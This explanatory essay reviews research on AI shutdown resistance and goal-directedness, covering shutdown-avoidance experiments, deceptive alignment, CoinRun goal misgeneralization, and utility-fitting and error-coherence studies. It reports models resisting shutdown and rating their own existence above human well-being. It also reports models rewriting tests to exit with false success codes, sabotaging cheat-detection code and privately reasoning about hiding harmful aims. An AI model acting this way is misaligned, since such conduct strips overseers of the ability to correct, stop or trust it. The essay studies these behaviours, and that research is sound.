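Telling a system to give shutdown priority can greatly reduce its resistance to being shut down. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A request to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind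 eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. None of these tests involved serious harm, so they are weak evidence of how a system with strong reasons to continue would behave.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the usual arguments don't yet establish that the danger justifies this loss. How worthwhile these solutions are therefore depends on how likely a capable system is to resist shutdown when it matters.

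### Answering questions and copying people

Some designs try to avoid choosing actions for their results. An oracle only answers questions, and an imitator does what a particular person would do. According to Arbital, there is a risk that planning may still arise inside both.

Suppose a team asks an oracle for the move most likely to win and then plays it. The moves are the same as a planning program's, and finding them takes the same search, but a person sees each answer before acting on it. If the team asks how to be sure of winning the match and the oracle recommends editing the result file, the captain can refuse. That protection is worth having, but it weakens as plans get longer. Many proposals for using oracles have people carry out plans the oracle provides, and a captain who can't follow a thousand-step plan may not notice the step that alters the file.

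An imitator doesn't need its designer to write a measure of success, but the person it copies has aims. According to Arbital, an AI that imitates someone who is planning must represent planning somewhere inside itself. If it copies well, it plans about as well as that person, for about the same ends. It may work faster or in many copies at once, but a perfect copy of a chess player has no better ideas than the player. Selecting only its best attempts would make it stronger and also turn it into a quantilizer.

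Arbital's broader worry is that planning could appear without anyone asking for it. Natural selection doesn't plan, but it selected for reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced people, who do. Developers who select hard for good answers could also produce a system that plans internally, because planning is an effective way to find good answers. The proof by Richens and colleagues makes part of this more plausible, since it shows that a broadly competent system needs forecasts, though not necessarily an aim of its own. Arbital presents the worry as a reason to expect difficulty and doesn't claim that every such design must fail.

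## Whether trained AI systems pursue a consistent goal

Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model. Developers train it, and what it then pursues, if anything, depends on what training has changed inside it. In reinforcement learning, actions that precede high reward become more likely. Suppose a chess program chooses between a safe line and a sharp one, and an adjustable number $\theta$ sets how often it plays safe:

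$$\pi(\text{safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

After each game in which it plays safe, a simple learning rule changes $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\bigl(1-\pi(\text{safe})\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ the average reward so far and $\alpha$ the size of the learning step. When $\theta$ is 0, the program plays safe half the time. If it then plays safe and wins, with $b=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, $\theta$ rises to 0.25 and the chance of playing safe rises to about 56%. The reward sets the direction and size of the change, but the program never sees it, and the rule doesn't write "winning is good" anywhere.

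A real network has billions of adjustable numbers, and training might shape some of them into a representation of winning. But the training rule strengthens whatever produced the well-rewarded moves, whether or not that was a goal.

### Learned planners and reinforced habits

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for plans. They think this is more likely when the system faces varied situations, because a compact search procedure can then do better than a long list of habits. Such a system would need a standard for ranking plans. It might have learned the intended standard, or one that merely correlated with high reward during training. It might also understand that it is in training and behave well so that developers don't change its goal, a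 behavior they call deceptive alignment.

Alex Turner, who led the work on theorems about power-seeking, warns in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against assuming that a trained system wants reward. In one example, a person presses a button to reinforce an AI system whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The system is dealing with rubbish and bins at those moments, so the button strengthens whatever led it to put the rubbish away. If the system has never earned reward by going after the button, training hasn't strengthened any tendency to do so.

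Under both accounts, a trained system can pursue something other than its reward. Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on an internal goal that guides a search, while Turner's account also fits a collection of tendencies triggered by different situations.

Turner's argument is a good answer to the claim that reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule reward-seeking out. If paying attention to the scorer leads to higher scores, training will strengthen that attention just as it strengthens putting rubbish away.

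### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear case of an agent learning a different goal from the intended one. The agent was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The layout changed from level to level during training, but the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere for the test, the agent still got past obstacles and enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

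Going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards did not favor learning one over the other. When the team placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

The experiment doesn't show whether the agent was planning a route to the far wall or had a strong habit of moving right. Either would explain the failure, and a designer who looked only at training scores wouldn't notice the problem. CoinRun agents are tiny and can't read instructions, so the result shows that such mistakes can happen, but not how often a modern language model makes them.

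### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit with a success code before it had checked anything. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that were open to such cheating.

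As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, roughly half its responses included private reasoning on how to hide harmful aims and appear well-behaved. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

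The team then added a line to the training prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, in more than 99% of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards for cheating were the same in both versions, so they alone can't explain what the model learned. One plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions strengthens a general tendency to act against people's wishes, whereas permitted cheating doesn't. But the researchers had supplied the tricks and chosen vulnerable tasks, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong this way.

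Narrow training can also produce misaligned answers without teaching a model to cheat. *Position* (2026) reports on models trained only on harmless but unusual preferences. Among the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Other researchers had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately insecure code. These results are a reason to doubt that every misaligned answer reflects a harmful lesson, but they don't explain why one line in the prompt made such a difference at Anthropic.

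A model that gives bad answers may also lack any stable bad goal. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put 175 questions to each model 20 times. They chose questions that were clear and had high stakes or an obvious good answer, so that a sincere speaker would have little excuse for contradictions. Another model sorted each set of answers into incompatible positions, and they measured the spread by

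$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers taking position $k$. Nineteen answers on one side and one on the other give a spread of about 0.2.

The 16 ordinary chat models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged 0.06. A model would get that average if, on three questions out of ten, one in twenty of its answers disagreed with the rest. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89, which is equivalent to having more than two equally common positions on every question. Another version, trained to exploit stated metrics, gave one answer claiming that it aimed to control any system it was part of and another claiming that it had no hidden goals. Its score on a school mathematics test had also fallen by 20 percentage points, so some of its contradictions may come from damaged abilities.

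Unlike Anthropic's model, these narrow versions learned from small sets of written examples. Their results are a reason not to infer a goal from the rate of bad answers alone. The ordinary models' good scores also need careful interpretation, because the questions favour positions that developers already train models to take. Graham and colleagues say that a model with a low spread isn't necessarily coherent.

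### A utility function fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a measure of success behind models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each option.

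They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their method treats it as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, to allow for inconsistent answers, and predicts that the model will prefer $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$. If one outcome's mean is 1 higher than another's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time.

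Utility functions fit the models' preferences better as the models grew. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. Some of the fitted utilities were troubling, including a higher value for a model's own existence than for human well-being. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

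Their circles test is good evidence that the answers aren't random. But a forced choice can't show whether a model has a preference between two outcomes, because a model that doesn't rank them still has to name one. Graham and colleagues describe a study in which Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to such comparisons, and GPT-4o chose it every time.

A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also, nearly always, prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. To test this, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same collection and wrote six variations of each, three with less of whatever made it desirable and three with more. Each outcome and its variations formed a seven-step ladder. The researchers compared 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often a model's preference for the ladder's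 outcome never fell at any step up the ladder.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one with or without it. The test is strict in counting one small dip anywhere on a ladder as a failure, but a model can also pass without distinguishing between the steps, by choosing the ladder's statement every time. The ladders also rely on another model's judgement of which version is better, so a model with unusual but consistent values could fail. Even so, Ajavi and colleagues have good reason to say that earlier work overstated how far a model's preferences carry over to new choices.

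A model's preferences may not guide its actions either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes they had ranked highly as a reward for better work. They conclude that consistent choices between pairs of outcomes aren't evidence that a model will act to bring about those outcomes in other settings. A utility function that summarises a model's choices therefore may not describe what the model works towards in other tasks.

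### How strongly a system pursues a goal

Other researchers start from behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it tends to choose those with high utility. Say a program picks the better of two moves 80% of the time. Someone who guesses at random gives each move a probability of 50%, while someone who assumes an imperfect pursuit of winning can give the better move 80%. The average gain in log probability is

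$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx0.19,$$

out of a possible 0.69 for a program that always picks the better move. The observer has to say which utility functions are allowed. If they include every function of whole histories, any fully predictable behaviour gets the top score, for the same reason that Shah could describe a twitching robot as a utility maximiser.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid this problem by favouring goals that reward only a few states or transitions. One version of their score divides the probability that a policy is nearly optimal for a random goal of this sort by the probability that it arose from picking actions at random. If a classifier gives an 80% chance that the policy came from a goal, the score is $0.8/0.2=4$. In environments with ten states, goal-directed policies spent less time in loops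 that led nowhere and kept more states within reach.

They also tried a version of the method on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. Their classifier could detect from a model's internal activity whether training had scored one word fragment in each answer or all of them, even on a dataset the classifier hadn't been trained on. This shows that training leaves a detectable trace, but a trace of how answers were scored isn't yet evidence that the model pursues a goal.

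In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal someone has given it. They test each model on parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan, and use the results to estimate how well it should do on the whole task. A model that does worse than this estimate has abilities it isn't fully using. Most of the models they tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short to some degree, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. These results are evidence about effort on assigned tasks, but a model could score perfectly without having any goal of its own.

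### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A system that reliably pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while a confused system should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to study how language models fail. They split a model's error on a task into a systematic part, called bias, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next:

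$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

They call variance divided by total error the model's error-incoherence. It is 0 if every attempt gives the same wrong result and 1 if the errors have no consistent direction.

For example, a model might attempt a programming task with four tests 30 times. Its code passes one test every time and each of the other three 18 times. The total error is the average failure rate, $3\times0.4/4=0.30$. The systematic part is the squared distance between the model's average result and a pass, $3\times0.4^2/4=0.12$. The remaining 0.18 is variance, which makes up $0.18/0.30=0.6$ of the error.

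The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), real software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training. The researchers normally collected at least 30 samples for each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they ran three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples.

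Across these tasks, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were less consistent. In a summary they revised after criticism, the researchers call the link between length and variance their most robust finding.

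Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error that came from variance in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it more. If the model in the programming example could average nine independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.18 to 0.02 while its systematic error stayed at 0.12, so most of the remaining error would be systematic. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts this way because it can't undo its earlier actions.

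The effect of scale was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced systematic error faster than variance, as if they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. In a separate survey, five people ranked animals, institutions, AI models and famous humans by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but eleven people's impressions are weak evidence about future machines.

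### Why a large share of variance is limited comfort

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the result will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That prediction depends on how the systematic part of the error behaves, and we can't tell the size of that part from variance's share of the error alone. For example, if error rose from 0.30 to 1.00 on a scale without an upper limit, and variance rose from 0.18 to 0.70, variance's share would increase from 0.6 to 0.7, but the systematic part would also rise, from 0.12 to 0.30.

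Variance's share of total error can also rise just because a model improves. If a better model passed the three difficult tests in 27 of 30 attempts instead of 18, total error would fall to 0.075 and variance to 0.0675. Variance's share would then be 0.9, even though the results would vary much less. When all the imperfect tests have the same pass rate, the share equals that rate.

The LessWrong writer RobertM makes a similar point in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, using the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million, which scores as extremely incoherent but hardly ever fails. He also objects that the small networks in the imitation experiment had the right goal but lacked the skill to reach it, so their systematic errors are little evidence about wrong goals. One of the researchers agreed that calling the measure "coherence" had caused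 confusion, and they now specify that it concerns errors.

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that he would much rather face RobertM's hypothetical model than one with mostly systematic errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. He added that a system scheming against its developers would show up as systematic error. That is true if the test catches the scheming, but if the system behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its only measured errors may be unintended ones, which can vary as much as those of a system that isn't scheming.

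A reader of RobertM's post gave a better reason to take the measure seriously. If training tends to make systems very good at reaching goals before it gives them the right one, powerful systems should fail consistently. Inconsistent errors are therefore some evidence against that fear, though the reader wasn't sure how strong. But the study's tasks had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training goals for those tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve. The study therefore gives little reassurance about specification gaming.

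Graham and colleagues found a more specific problem with the multiple-choice results. Let $p_g$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct and $p_m$ the share that match its most common answer. When each answer is a single letter, the share of variance for a question is roughly

$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}.$$

If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the result is 1, however rarely the model errs. So a model that is right eight times out of nine counts as completely incoherent, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. As models improve, more of their most common answers are correct, which raises the overall figure.

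Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. This is strong evidence against reading the multiple-choice results as a sign that larger models contradict themselves more. It doesn't directly undermine the finding about longer reasoning, because much of the evidence for that finding comes from other tasks or from models that gave a probability for each option.

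That finding has a different weakness. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of a question's answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

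Studies of AI agents have found both inconsistent behavior and consistent mistakes. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of 11 families of leading models, agents that could do a long task sometimes gradually drifted from the usual successful method. On tasks where they always failed, they tended to take the same wrong path. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models over 8,000 runs. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on tasks where an agent acted consistently and 41% to 65% where it didn't. On the hardest questions, though, accuracy was lower when agents acted consistently for three of the four models, and agents often settled confidently on a wrong answer.

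### Consequentialist by nature or by training

Suppose a programming agent has to finish a piece of software and could slightly improve its chances by seizing control of other people's computers. Would a very capable agent consider that plan and carry it out?

Some people expect that an AI agent trained to write code wouldn't seize computers to make the code more likely to exist, unless training had pushed it to do so. They think training has reinforced the activity of writing code rather than the pursuit of that outcome. The agent might follow the argument for seizing computers, find no flaw in it and go on writing code, as people often do when a clever argument fails to move them. Experts in established fields also tend to recognise a good move from long practice, and working everything out from its consequences is often a sign of inexperience.

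Their opponents think established fields are the wrong place to look. They argue that following established practice works where others have already found what works, but people did not reach the Moon that way. Planning by results is most valuable in new situations and under fierce competition, which is where people most want help from powerful AI. On this view, it is also a fact about the world that certain drastic plans would achieve a goal, so any sufficiently strong search for ways to achieve it will find them.

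The reply is that plans come from systems developers have trained, so they aren't drawn at random from all the plans that would work. A system's habits can determine which plans it considers, and a planner that never considers seizing computers can still be good at programming. Even if that is right, somebody else might build a stronger system without such habits, perhaps with less effort. That is a serious worry about competition between developers, but anyone who raises it grants that a capable system needn't be consequentialist in all its choices.

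Companies are training AI systems to do longer and longer tasks, which favours the opponents' side. Several readers of RobertM's post argued that a system can't solve a new problem through a long chain of steps unless it keeps track of their purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept trying to get past their scorer, taking many steps outside their assigned task, so trained systems can already pursue an unwanted aim with some persistence.

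A system can keep to one purpose throughout a task without having one purpose across all its tasks. Another reader pointed out that people get better at each of their projects without those projects serving a single larger one, and that someone who takes up acrobatics may gain a skill that serves nothing else in their life. A language model could likewise plan ruthlessly within a programming job and have no goal that carries over to the next. To find out whether it has such a goal, researchers would have to follow the same system through many long, unrelated jobs and see whether it gave up success in some to gain something in others. Choices between pairs of sentences or repeated attempts at one exam question can't show this.
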